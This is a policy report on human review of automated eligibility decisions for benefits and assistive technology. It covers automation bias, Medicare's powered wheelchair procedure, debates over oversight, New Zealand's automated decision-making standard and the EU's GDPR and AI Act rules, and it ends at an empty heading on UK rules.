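# Human Review of Automated Eligibility Decisions and Automation Bias

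## How automated eligibility decisions are made and where people take part

An eligibility decision determines whether a person qualifies for a service, and at what level or amount. Public bodies, insurers, schools and examination boards make thousands of these decisions, about wheelchairs, home care, unemployment benefit or extra time in an examination, and many now use software for part of the work. Here, "tool" means any software that scores, classifies or recommends, whether it runs on fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model. A reviewer is a person who checks the tool's output before or after it takes effect. A reviewer overrides the tool by replacing its result with a different one.

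Automated eligibility checks are spreading in the United States. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), Florida's 2027 budget includes an AI system to check eligibility for food assistance. Food assistance and Medicaid, the health insurance for people on low incomes, will require more frequent eligibility checks from 2027, and some of that work is going to AI instead of government staff.

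Automated eligibility decisions can be wrong in two ways. A wrongful refusal denies someone an award they met the criteria for, or gives them a lower one. A wrongful approval gives an award to someone who did not meet the criteria.

### One application for a powered wheelchair

Medicare, the US federal health insurance for older people and some disabled people, publishes its procedure for powered wheelchairs in unusual detail. Private insurers under contract to Medicare make the decisions by reviewing medical records. An automated tool could apply Medicare's criteria before the contractor's reviewer opens the file.

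The first stage is collecting evidence. A doctor or other practitioner sees the patient face to face and writes an order stating a medical need for a power wheelchair in the home. These are the basic conditions in *Practitioner & DMEPOS Supplier Information on Power Mobility Devices* (2022), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. The supplier delivering the chair adds a specialist's evaluation and a statement that the specialist has no financial tie to the supplier, and submits the request.

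Many problems arise at this stage, before any software runs. *Top Reasons for Condition of Payment Prior Authorization Power Mobility Device Non-Affirmative*, from the contractor CGS, includes orders written by a practitioner other than the one who did the examination, which the statute forbids. *Top Reasons for Power Mobility Devices (PMD) Non-Affirmations*, from another contractor, Noridian, attributes 11% of refusals from July to September 2024 to examination records that did not show that the patient's arms were too weak for a well-fitted manual wheelchair. Some of those patients may well have had arms that weak and a doctor who did not record it. Such a refusal is correct based on the file but still wrongful, because the definition depends on the person rather than the paperwork. A reviewer who sees only the file can discover the error only by asking for more information.

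Next, somebody turns the documents into data. CMS's *Prior Authorization Process for Certain Durable Medical Equipment, Prosthetics, Orthotics, and Supplies* (2026) lists what a request should include, such as the Medicare number, the diagnosis code, the code for the chair and whether the case is urgent. A tool would also need the examination as a set of answers, so a note that the patient "manages the corridor on good days" has to become a yes or a no. A mistake here is hard to see later because the tool will apply its rules correctly to the wrong entry. Even a small mistake can change the decision. Axios gives the example of people who lose benefits they qualify for because they reported slightly different incomes on different applications.

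Then comes scoring. CMS's *Mobility Assistive Equipment (MAE)* (2005) sets out nine questions in a fixed order, and CMS itself calls this an "algorithmic process". The opening four concern the person:

1. Does a mobility limitation significantly impair everyday activities at home, such as dressing or using the toilet?
2. Do other conditions, such as poor vision or impaired cognition, limit those activities too?
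3. Can a caregiver or treatment compensate for those conditions well enough?
4. Can the person or a caregiver operate the equipment safely and consistently, and are they willing to?

The remaining five work upwards through the equipment:

5. Would a cane or walker be enough?
6. Does the home allow for a wheelchair or scooter?
7. Are the person's arms good enough to propel a manual wheelchair?
8. Does the person have the strength and stability for a scooter?
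9. Does the person need the additional features of a powered wheelchair?

Because the questions run in sequence, one wrong answer can prevent the tool from reaching the later ones. A tool that wrongly answers "yes" to question seven would recommend a manual wheelchair and never reach question nine. The applicant has then been wrongly refused, though the case could easily appear as an approval in the agency's statistics.

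Software can follow the order of the questions, but it cannot determine from the rules alone what counts as "significantly", or whether someone finishes dressing within what CMS calls a "reasonable time frame". This is a discretionary decision because its criteria call for judgement as well as checking facts. Putting the nine questions into a fixed-rule tool moves that judgement to whoever fills in the answers, who may not realise they are exercising it.

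The tool then recommends approval, refusal, or a smaller award. People take part mostly in advance, by deciding what the tool does with incomplete or borderline files. If the tool recommends refusal only because a document is missing, the recommendation looks to the reviewer like a conclusion about the applicant. CMS treats a refused request as incomplete and has the contractor list the missing documents, which is a better default.

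The contractor has five business days to review the medical record and decide, and aims for two in urgent cases. If the contractor used an automated tool, the reviewer would also have a recommendation to accept or override, and might read the file only far enough to confirm it. Since June 2026, CMS has exempted suppliers from this review if they made at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. For those suppliers, the contractor checks a sample of ten claims after payment.

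CMS's *Prior Authorization and Pre-Claim Review Program Stats for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) covers contractors' reviews of all equipment that needs advance approval. Powered mobility devices make up 46 of the 67 items. Contractors approved 72.9% of the requests they completed, and an outside auditor who re-examined 960 decisions agreed with every one. But when people appealed denied claims, the contractors reversed 38.4% of those denials, most often because the appeal included new documents. The auditor probably worked from the same files as the contractors, which would explain both results. In that case, the audit tested whether decisions were consistent with the files, but not whether the files described people accurately. The 38.4% is not a reliable error rate either, because people appealed only 1,165 of 94,401 denials, a little over 1%, and those cases were probably not typical.

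The contractor then sends a decision letter to whoever submitted the request, normally the supplier. The patient gets a copy on request or if the contractor chooses to send one, so a patient could hear of a refusal late, or only from the supplier.

In an appeal, the applicant challenges a decision after it is made, either inside the agency or before an outside body. Medicare's refusal of advance approval cannot be appealed, because CMS does not count it as a payment decision. To open an appeal, someone has to submit a claim for the chair, which Medicare will certainly deny, and then contest the denial. The supplier may also resubmit the request for approval as often as it likes. This works well enough for a missing signature, but it seems a poor remedy when the patient and the contractor disagree about what the same evidence means.

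### Fixed rules, statistical models and language models

A fixed-rule tool applies conditions that people wrote down beforehand, such as an income limit. Spain's experience with BOSCO is a good reason to cover such tools in a policy on automated decisions, even though they contain no AI and are meant only to carry out the law. BOSCO is the government program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, using data from bodies such as the tax agency and the social security administration. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, built its own calculator for the same discount. According to an account published by the Italian university LUMSA, people who used both got results that did not match, and BOSCO was turning down applicants who had a right to the discount. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) adds that Civio obtained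 the program's specification and test cases through a transparency request and used them to show that the errors lay in the design. Civio spent years in litigation over the source code, until Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, ruled for disclosure in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025).

A program built on a misread rule gets every affected case wrong, while an official who misreads the rule gets only some wrong. The program's consistency can look like reliability. Fixed rules can also set amounts. In Australian aged care, an algorithm sorts older people into funding levels, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*.

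BOSCO also shows how a person can be present without reviewing anything. The electricity retailer runs the check, so somebody at a company handles the application, but Civio maintains in *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) that BOSCO makes decisions with no official intervening. The government's lawyer answered that the program is only an instrument within an administrative procedure, and that courts can still examine the resulting decision. That may be right about the courts, but it does not put a reviewer into the procedure. A person who enters data has at most checked the data. To review the result, that person would have to compare it with the evidence and the criteria after the tool produces it, and be able to override it. A clerk who notices an absurd result might telephone someone as a favour to the applicant, but an agency cannot rely on that.

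A statistical model works from past cases instead of written conditions. It may estimate how likely something is, or how closely one case resembles another. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US Social Security Administration used the second approach to group similar cases so that its adjudicators could work through them together. The adjudicators still made every decision. Models that score applicants carry more risk. Martin and colleagues warn that a model may learn the biases in old decisions, and that its performance tends to decline as conditions change. Scores are also harder to review than the results of fixed rules, because the reviewer has no clause of the regulations to check them against.

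Agencies use language models, which generate text, to summarise files or draft decisions. Nevada's employment agency commissioned one from Google for unemployment appeals. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a referee, who is a state employee, hears the case. The tool processes the material from the hearing, checks it against state law and drafts a ruling, which the referee signs off. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and did not draw on all the documents. The agency's director said both problems had been fixed. An opinion piece, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, reports that the tool is now in use and that claimants cannot opt out.

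The tool drafts a ruling in about five minutes, and the referee takes another 10 to 30 to check it. Without the tool, a ruling took from 10 minutes to several hours. The tool therefore saves no time on the simplest cases, and it saves time on long ones only if the referee does not reread the whole file. A lawyer quoted in Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases*, published during the planning stage, pointed out that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's. The referee's check is more important as a result, because a factual mistake missed at that stage may never be corrected.

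Tools of the same kind can differ in how much they influence the outcome. Martin and colleagues rank nine uses by probable influence, from gathering documents into one file up to deciding a claim with no human involved. Their example of the latter is Michigan's unemployment system, which falsely accused thousands of people of fraud. They argue that safeguards should grow with the tool's autonomy, and that regulating a text scanner as strictly as a system that decides claims would only slow down agencies that already make people wait too long. This is persuasive, but they place summarising documents near the low end, which seems to understate its influence when the reviewer reads the summary instead of the file. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), who studied language tools on child-welfare case records, found that the tools missed developments in a case that call for a social worker's trained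 judgement, which is where staff would have wanted help.

### Automation bias, and errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output with too little scrutiny, so that people make errors they would not have made unaided. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the public sector, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) describe it as an attitude in which the operator defers to the system so much that they overlook or ignore evidence that it is failing. They add that it affects experts as much as novices. The definition based on errors is more useful for someone running a review, because errors are much easier to count than attitudes.

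Automation bias covers only errors that people would not have made unaided, and unaided people also make many mistakes. Martin and colleagues cite official figures showing that in 2022 nearly half of all refusals of US food assistance either rested on an incorrect human decision or lacked proper notice. The share of wrong decisions alone is lower, because the figure also includes faulty procedure. A reviewer who confirms a wrong refusal may have deferred to the tool, or may have misjudged the case as they would have on their own. Telling these apart requires a comparison with people who decide without the tool, which experiments on automation bias provide.

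Reviewers who use an automated tool can make two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice. For example, a reviewer might confirm the tool's recommendation to refuse a powered wheelchair even though a therapist's report in the file shows that the applicant cannot push a manual one. An error of omission is missing something that the tool did not flag. If a tool meant to flag conflicting documents misses a disagreement between the doctor and the therapist about how well the applicant can use their arms, the reviewer may not compare their reports. Errors of omission are harder for an agency to trace because its records contain no ignored warning.

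### An invented programme with 10,000 applications

Agencies seldom publish how often their tools wrongly recommend approval or refusal, so this example and all the figures in the table are invented. The example is an assistive-technology programme that provides disabled people with equipment or software, such as wheelchairs, speech devices and screen readers. It receives 10,000 applications a year. Its tool recommends 7,000 approvals, 350 of them wrong, and 3,000 refusals, 450 of them wrong.

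| Tool's recommendation | Applicant meets the criteria | Applicant does not meet them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 6,650 | 350 | 7,000 |
| Refuse | 450 | 2,550 | 3,000 |
| Total | 7,100 | 2,900 | 10,000 |

If reviewers confirmed every recommendation, the invented programme would make 450 wrongful refusals and 350 wrongful approvals a year. Its tool is right in 9,200 of 10,000 cases, or 92%. That would satisfy the contract in Nevada, which according to The Nevada Independent required state workers to judge nine rulings in ten correct. A tool that made all 800 of its mistakes by refusing people who met the criteria would also satisfy it, because a single accuracy figure does not separate the two kinds of error. In the invented programme, a reviewer would find that 15% of the recommended refusals were wrong, or about one in seven, compared with 5% of the recommended approvals, or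 one in twenty.

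## Deciding which decisions a person should review

An agency can have people review every recommendation its tool makes, or none. It can also limit review to refusals, a random sample, cases the tool marks as uncertain, or decisions that applicants appeal.

The table compares the workload of four of these options in the invented assistive-technology programme, where the tool recommends 7,000 approvals and 3,000 refusals a year. All the figures are invented, including the 30 minutes allowed for each review. The last column shows the most errors reviewers could correct, which would require them to notice every error in the files they open.

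| What a person reviews | Cases a year | Hours a year | Wrong recommendations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every case | 10,000 | 5,000 | 800 |
| All recommended refusals | 3,000 | 1,500 | 450 |
| A random 10% of recommended approvals | 700 | 350 | about 35 |

### What speaks for and against each option

Having no review is defensible when the criteria are simple and there are very many cases. New Zealand automatically grants a winter heating payment to people who already receive a qualifying benefit or pension. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025), granting it by hand to more than 900,000 people would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks, or roughly 13 minutes a person, assuming eight-hour days. The ministry was arguing for wider powers to automate, so it had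 an incentive to choose a striking example, but it is hard to see what staff would add in those 13 minutes. However, a mistake in the program affects everyone it applies to, as happened with Spain's electricity discount, so an agency that skips review needs to test the program thoroughly and keep testing it.

Reviewing every case gives a person the chance to catch any error. In the invented programme, it would take about three full-time reviewers, who would find nothing to correct in 92% of files. Reviewing every case also delays applicants whom the tool correctly approved. Agencies are likely to save staff time by shortening the reviews. If the invented programme had only 1,500 hours for review and still covered every case, reviewers would have nine minutes per file, which is probably too little to read a therapist's report and compare it with the criteria.

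The same 1,500 hours would be enough for a 30-minute review of every recommended refusal. Reviewers in the hypothetical programme would come across a wrong recommendation about every three hours and twenty minutes, compared with every ten hours if they reviewed approvals. But nobody would review the approvals, which may include manual wheelchairs granted in place of powered ones. A rule that sends refusals to a person should therefore also cover any award smaller than requested.

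Reviewing a random sample corrects few errors. The 10% sample in the invented programme would leave about 315 of the 350 wrongful approvals in place. But the agency can use it to estimate how often the tool is wrong in cases that nobody would otherwise open. A sample of 700 would usually contain between 24 and 46 errors, which is precise enough to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one. Much smaller samples are of little use for this. If one claim in twenty were wrong, a sample of ten, like the one Medicare's contractors take from exempt suppliers, would contain no errors about 60% of the time.

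Sending uncertain cases to a person may be the most efficient choice if the tool's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. The agency can check this by measuring how many of the cases marked uncertain are wrong. In the invented programme, reviewing them would be a better use of time than reviewing cases picked at random if more than 8% were wrong, and better than reviewing the recommended refusals if more than 15% were. But a tool can assign high certainty to a wrong decision, especially if somebody entered the wrong data. A fixed-rule tool usually has no measure of uncertainty, so the agency has to write its own triggers for review.

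Reviewing decisions only on appeal costs the least, and an appeal often brings evidence that the original file lacked. But it depends on applicants knowing that something went wrong and having the energy to fight it. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to the Australian Senate from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) object that the harm has already happened by the time of an appeal and that most people lack the knowledge or resources to seek a review. They report that 73% of the appeals against Australia's disability insurance agency in 2024–25 ended with a changed decision. This suggests that many people who did not appeal would have had a good case, though it does not mean that 73% of all the agency's decisions were wrong.

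If refused applicants in the invented programme appealed as rarely as people did against Medicare's denials, a little over 1% of the time, the agency would hear about 37 appeals. Even if all of them came from people who met the criteria, at least 413 of the 450 wrongful refusals would stand.

For a programme like the invented one, a sensible starting point is to review every recommended refusal and a random 10% of the approvals. This takes 1,850 hours and covers all 450 wrong refusals. Whether to keep this approach depends on what the criteria require and how well the reviewers find errors.

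### Factual and discretionary criteria

Brennan and colleagues use a hypothetical to show which decisions suit automation. In the first version, a law grants a benefit to anyone listed as a citizen in a particular database. The decision depends only on whether the name is there, and software can usually check that faster than a clerk and at least as accurately. In the second version, the benefit goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. Citizenship is still a factual criterion, but somebody has to judge how likely the applicant is to become poor. Simple tools apply fixed categories and miss unusual circumstances. More sophisticated tools rely on patterns in other people's data, which may be a poor guide to an applicant whose situation is rare.

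The first law in this hypothetical is easier to automate than most real ones because eligibility depends on the database entry itself, whereas under most laws it depends on facts about the person. If a benefit goes to citizens and the database omits someone who naturalised last month, the tool will wrongly refuse that person. Decisions based on factual criteria therefore also need review when the records are unreliable, although the reviewer only has to check the record, which takes little judgement.

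This distinction is hard to apply to assistive technology because so much depends on what a person "needs". Suppose an applicant with partial sight asks for a screen reader. She can read enlarged text for about an hour before her eyes tire. An optometrist can measure her sight, but two careful reviewers could still disagree about whether she needs the software. The answer depends on how much she reads for work, whether magnification would be enough, and how much tiredness it is reasonable to expect her to accept by the end of the day.

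An agency might replace that question with a cut-off, so that anyone whose sight falls below a certain level gets a screen reader. The tool can then decide every case, and it will treat people with the same measurement alike. But whoever chose the cut-off made one judgement for everyone, and an applicant just above it has no chance to explain why her case is different. This may be acceptable for granting equipment, since people well below the cut-off almost certainly need it, but being above the cut-off is a poor reason to refuse someone.

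Most decisions on assistive technology mix factual and discretionary criteria. A tool can answer the factual questions, such as whether the applicant lives in the area, whether she received the same item last year and whether a doorway is wide enough for a wheelchair, and leave a person to judge need. It is better to classify each criterion than the whole decision, because a decision with nine factual criteria and one discretionary one is still discretionary if the applicant's case depends on the discretionary one.

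Brennan and colleagues want genuine human oversight whenever a decision could harm the person, involves judgement, or carries a risk of error that a person could reduce. The first condition covers even purely factual refusals, since these can be harmful. The third is demanding, because an agency would have to know that its reviewers actually reduce errors.

### Approving automatically and leaving refusals to people

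An agency can let the tool approve applications by itself but allow only a person to refuse them. In the invented programme, 6,650 people who met the criteria would get their equipment without waiting for a reviewer, and nobody would be refused by software alone. Brennan and colleagues generally oppose automating judgement, but would allow a narrow exception like this where automation unambiguously benefits the person.

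New Zealand's rules for child support payments included a similar preference. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Official Information Act request* (2025), staff could replace an automated decision with their own only if theirs was more favourable to the person.

The drawback is that wrongful approvals go through. In the invented programme, reviewing all 7,000 approvals would take 3,500 hours, or ten hours for each wrongful approval found, even if reviewers missed nothing. In purely financial terms, the review is worthwhile if the average wrongful approval costs more than ten hours of a reviewer's time. A powered wheelchair almost certainly costs more than that, but a handheld magnifier does not. An agency could reasonably have a person also check approvals above a set price, as long as the checks don't make people who plainly qualify wait longer.

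Wrongful approvals can also hurt people. Someone who cannot operate a powered wheelchair safely may be injured in one. If the budget is fixed, giving equipment to someone who does not meet the criteria may leave someone else waiting. If the agency wrongly pays cash benefits, it may later demand the money back from a person who has already spent it.

Wrongful approvals may also increase once applicants or suppliers learn which answers lead to automatic approval. The agency is most likely to notice the increase through the random sample, which is a good reason to keep the sample even though it corrects few errors.

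### Green's argument that oversight can protect bad tools

All of these options depend on reviewers being able to find the tool's errors. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that they mostly cannot. He surveyed 41 documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals, that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and compared the expectations in them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. In his reading, people tend to follow wrong advice and override correct advice, and training reduces the problem but does not remove it.

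Human review is difficult partly because an agency adopts a tool expecting it to predict better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot the tool's mistakes. Green thinks this is harder than making the decision from scratch. He also finds the purpose of review confused. There is no point in showing a judge a risk score if it may never change a sentence, yet Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated score when sentencing, and upheld one sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed it without the score.

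Green's more serious criticism is that requiring human oversight can legitimise a bad tool. Officials who would hesitate to let a tool decide alone may accept it once someone promises that a person will check its decisions. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers should get. According to Green, the agency praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but described it as only a "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer, who did not choose the tool and may have had little time to question it.

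*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a similar mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm is bad at something and add a person who is supposed to be good at it. But the combination behaves differently from either of its parts, so the person may no longer be good at it when working with the algorithm.

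Green does not conclude that agencies should remove the reviewers and let the tools run. He wants agencies to justify a tool before they adopt it, in two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why the tool is acceptable, suits the decision and is trustworthy. If people are to oversee it, the agency must show with evidence that they can do so and that the tool improves their decisions.
2. The public or an elected body reviews the explanation, and the agency may use the tool only if they approve it.

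In the first stage, how much the agency may automate depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. A trustworthy tool can make most decisions that need little discretion, and Green warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. An untrustworthy tool should have no part in decisions that need a lot of discretion. In the remaining combinations, people should decide alone unless research shows that the tool helps them. Most decisions about need in assistive technology require judgement, so even a trustworthy tool would have a role only if research showed that it helped people make them.

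The evidence would come from experiments before the tool goes live, first with members of the public, who are easier to recruit, and then with the staff who would use it. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor overrides afterwards. As an example of public approval, Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

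In the invented programme, 15% of the tool's recommended refusals are wrong. Green would tell the agency to improve the tool or stop using it, rather than hire people to override it 450 times a year. This is good advice if many of the errors share a cause, such as a misread rule, because one repair would prevent all the errors with that cause. It helps less if the errors occur because a doctor left something out of the notes.

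### Replies to Green

One reply is that people deciding without a tool also make mistakes and disagree with each other. Green accepts this, and cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants. Yet his proposal makes human decisions the default whenever there is no evidence for combining people and tools, and it doesn't require evidence that people do well alone. The official figures on faulty refusals of American food assistance suggest that this default can be bad. It seems fairer to give the same test cases to staff who use the tool and staff who don't, and compare their errors. The agency could then find that the tool makes its reviewers worse, or that its old procedure was worse than it had realised.

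The other reply is that some review catches errors that nothing else would. Green concedes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk tool's errors. Testing the tool against past files would not reveal what a doctor forgot to record, but a reviewer could find out by phoning the doctor. This supports giving reviewers the time and authority to ask questions, but it offers little support for a review in which a person reads the tool's recommendation and clicks "confirm".

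Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) take a position between these views in *Rethinking the Loop*, written for two American organisations that work on technology in public benefits. Like Green, they want agencies to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate at all. But they also want people involved in individual decisions, and they hold that oversight improves outcomes and reduces harm, though it does not solve every problem. They offer little evidence that oversight has these benefits. Their source for the claim is Green's article, which mostly argues the opposite, and they acknowledge that research does not yet show which kinds of oversight work in benefits programmes.

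An agency that already runs a tool cannot wait for that research. It should probably keep having people review refusals for now, because ending that review would leave applicants with even less protection, and start measuring which errors the reviewers catch. It should not cite the reviewers as proof that the tool is safe.

### New Zealand's Automated Decision-Making Standard

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development has had to answer many of these questions in its Automated Decision-Making Standard, which governs automated decisions about benefits and other support. The current version, published in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), took effect on 7 May 2026. Later that month, parliament passed a law under urgency that lets the ministry automate many more benefit decisions. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026)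 reports that the ministry said the changes would not involve generative AI.

The Ministry of Social Development's *Automated Decision Making Standard* defines an automated decision as one with no substantial human involvement, and it places most human review after the decision. Before automating, the ministry must assess whether the process is accurate and whether it could deny people their correct entitlement. After that, a person reviews a case if someone challenges the result. The 2022 version required only that this review not be automated. The 2026 version also requires that reviewers have the power to correct the decision and to look beyond the details that the automated process considered. This is an improvement because a reviewer who can look only at the data the tool used will tend to reach the same answer.

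The Standard allows the Ministry of Social Development to automate discretionary decisions if it first identifies the legal risks and the manager accountable for the process then removes, reduces or accepts them. *Automated decision-making*, a public page from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, gives a simpler account, associating automation with repetitive tasks that need no discretion from staff. Yet the ministry had acknowledged in its impact statement that some of its automated processes contained discretionary decisions.

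If the ministry cannot sufficiently reduce bias in an automated process, it must add "substantial human involvement". It may do the same when monitoring uncovers other problems. The decision then no longer counts as automated, so the Standard's requirements for automated decisions no longer apply. The Standard does not define "substantial" or require evidence that the added person corrects the bias. A tool with a known fault can therefore stay in use because somebody is there to watch it, which is very close to what Green warns about.

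The new law also shows how the placement of human review can favour stopping payments over continuing them. The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), an official summary of the bill, explains how regular benefit reviews will work. If a person confirms that their details are correct, the system normally continues the benefit, but if they have reported no change in their income, housing costs or disability costs for three years, staff must first consider whether to ask for more information. If the person does not reply in time, the system suspends the benefit automatically. Staff therefore check some decisions to continue benefits, but no one checks these suspensions before they take effect.

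Checking whether someone replied by the deadline is a factual matter, but deciding whether they had a good reason not to takes judgement. The Ministry of Social Development recognises that some disabled people may struggle to respond to medical reviews in time, and it can grant extensions. However, a person who is too ill to answer a letter may also be too ill to request an extension. A phone call from staff before each suspension would be a better use of review time than many of the checks on continuing payments.

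CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* criticises the New Zealand government's promise to automate only "straightforward" decisions. The disability organisation points out that the word has no fixed meaning and that the Ministry of Social Development decides what it covers. It adds that the Standard is the ministry's own document, which it can change without going to parliament. The ministry can change the text this way, but legislation requires it to have a standard and to consult the Privacy Commissioner about changes. The ministry reports that the commissioner's office supported stronger safeguards but remained concerned about such a broad power to automate.

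Under the Standard, most human review happens only after someone objects, so the Ministry of Social Development needs to know what people are objecting to. When someone asked in 2025 how many complaints it had received about automated decisions, the ministry could not say because it does not sort complaints by topic.

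## What the law counts as human review

Laws elsewhere use phrases similar to New Zealand's "substantial human involvement", and an applicant's rights can depend on what those phrases mean. Under the European Union's data protection law, the strictest rules apply only if no person took a meaningful part in the decision. Under the EU's AI Act, an agency will have duties even when a person makes the final decision. Adding a reviewer can therefore exempt an agency from the strictest data protection rules while leaving all its AI Act duties in place.

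### GDPR Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018 and binds public bodies as well as companies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Refusing someone a benefit or a wheelchair almost certainly has such an effect. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 prohibits these decisions in principle, so it protects applicants even if they do not invoke it.

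Article 22 allows exceptions if a contract with the person makes automating the decision necessary, if EU or national law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Decisions on assistive technology nearly always use health data, for which the rules are stricter. The agency needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases. Consent seems a doubtful basis when the agency is the applicant's only realistic source of a wheelchair, so a public programme should probably rely on a law.

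Where an exception applies, the applicant may demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 22 expressly grants these rights only under the contract and consent exceptions. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide them too, which matters more to people dealing with public agencies.

The regulation does not say how much human involvement makes a decision more than "solely" automated. The European data protection authorities' joint guidelines expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises the guidelines' advice that reviewers should check the recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. "Routinely" must mean without a real check, since someone reviewing an accurate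 tool will rightly accept most of its recommendations. The guidelines are persuasive but do not bind the courts.

### SCHUFA and scores from another organisation

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

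The CJEU disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability that a computer calculates, and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's view, it would have owed the applicant no explanation because it decided nothing, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

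The same could happen with applications for assistive technology. Suppose a council pays a company to score applicants' needs from their medical records, and council staff refuse almost everyone below a certain score. The company would then probably be making automated decisions under Article 22, even though a council officer signs each letter. It would need to meet one of the article's exceptions and explain its scoring to applicants who asked.

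It is less clear how strongly an organisation must rely on a score before the ruling applies. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU took the finding about the banks from the referring court. It set no percentage of its own. The ruling is also harder to apply when one agency both runs the tool and employs the reviewer, because that agency can explain the score and the applicant knows whom to ask. In that case, the regulators' test of meaningful involvement is the safer guide. But the court also reasoned that organisations should not be able to avoid Article 22 by calling a score preparatory, and an agency whose staff sign every recommendation seems open to the same objection.

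### The AI Act's duties on oversight

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This very likely covers such systems in a public wheelchair programme.

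The education entry covers admission, the evaluation of learning outcomes, the level of education a person can get, and the detection of cheating in tests. It does not mention educational accommodations, and a tool that recommends extra exam time does not clearly fit any of the four areas. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026), they are not binding, and the Commission could still revise them after the consultation, which ran until 23 June 2026.

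The Act leaves out some tools that affect eligibility. A listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people by evaluating personal characteristics such as their health or behaviour. The Act also does not count software as AI if it only carries out rules people wrote, so it probably would not cover BOSCO, the Spanish program that wrongly turned down applicants for the electricity discount. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers automated processing of any kind.

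For high-risk systems, three articles matter most to someone setting up a review:

- Article 14 binds the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The provider must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.
- Article 26 binds the deployer, which here is the agency using the system. The agency must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them.
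- Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Laws rarely name automation bias, but awareness of it is a modest requirement. A reviewer can know about the bias and still miss a therapist's report that contradicts the tool. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the agency to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

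Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and the European Commission gives the same date on its help page for the Act. The high-risk rules will apply to tools already in use by then only if somebody significantly changes their design, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private examination board might never have to comply if it keeps using an older tool without significantly changing its design.

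Article 86 formally applies already. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, which do not include Article 86. But Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part. An applicant who demands an explanation today may be told that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. That reply seems plausible, though a court could disagree.

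The Act's rule on AI literacy has applied since February 2025. It originally required agencies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Under the European Union's Omnibus amendment, agencies only have to take measures that support such understanding.

### The United Kingdom's new rules

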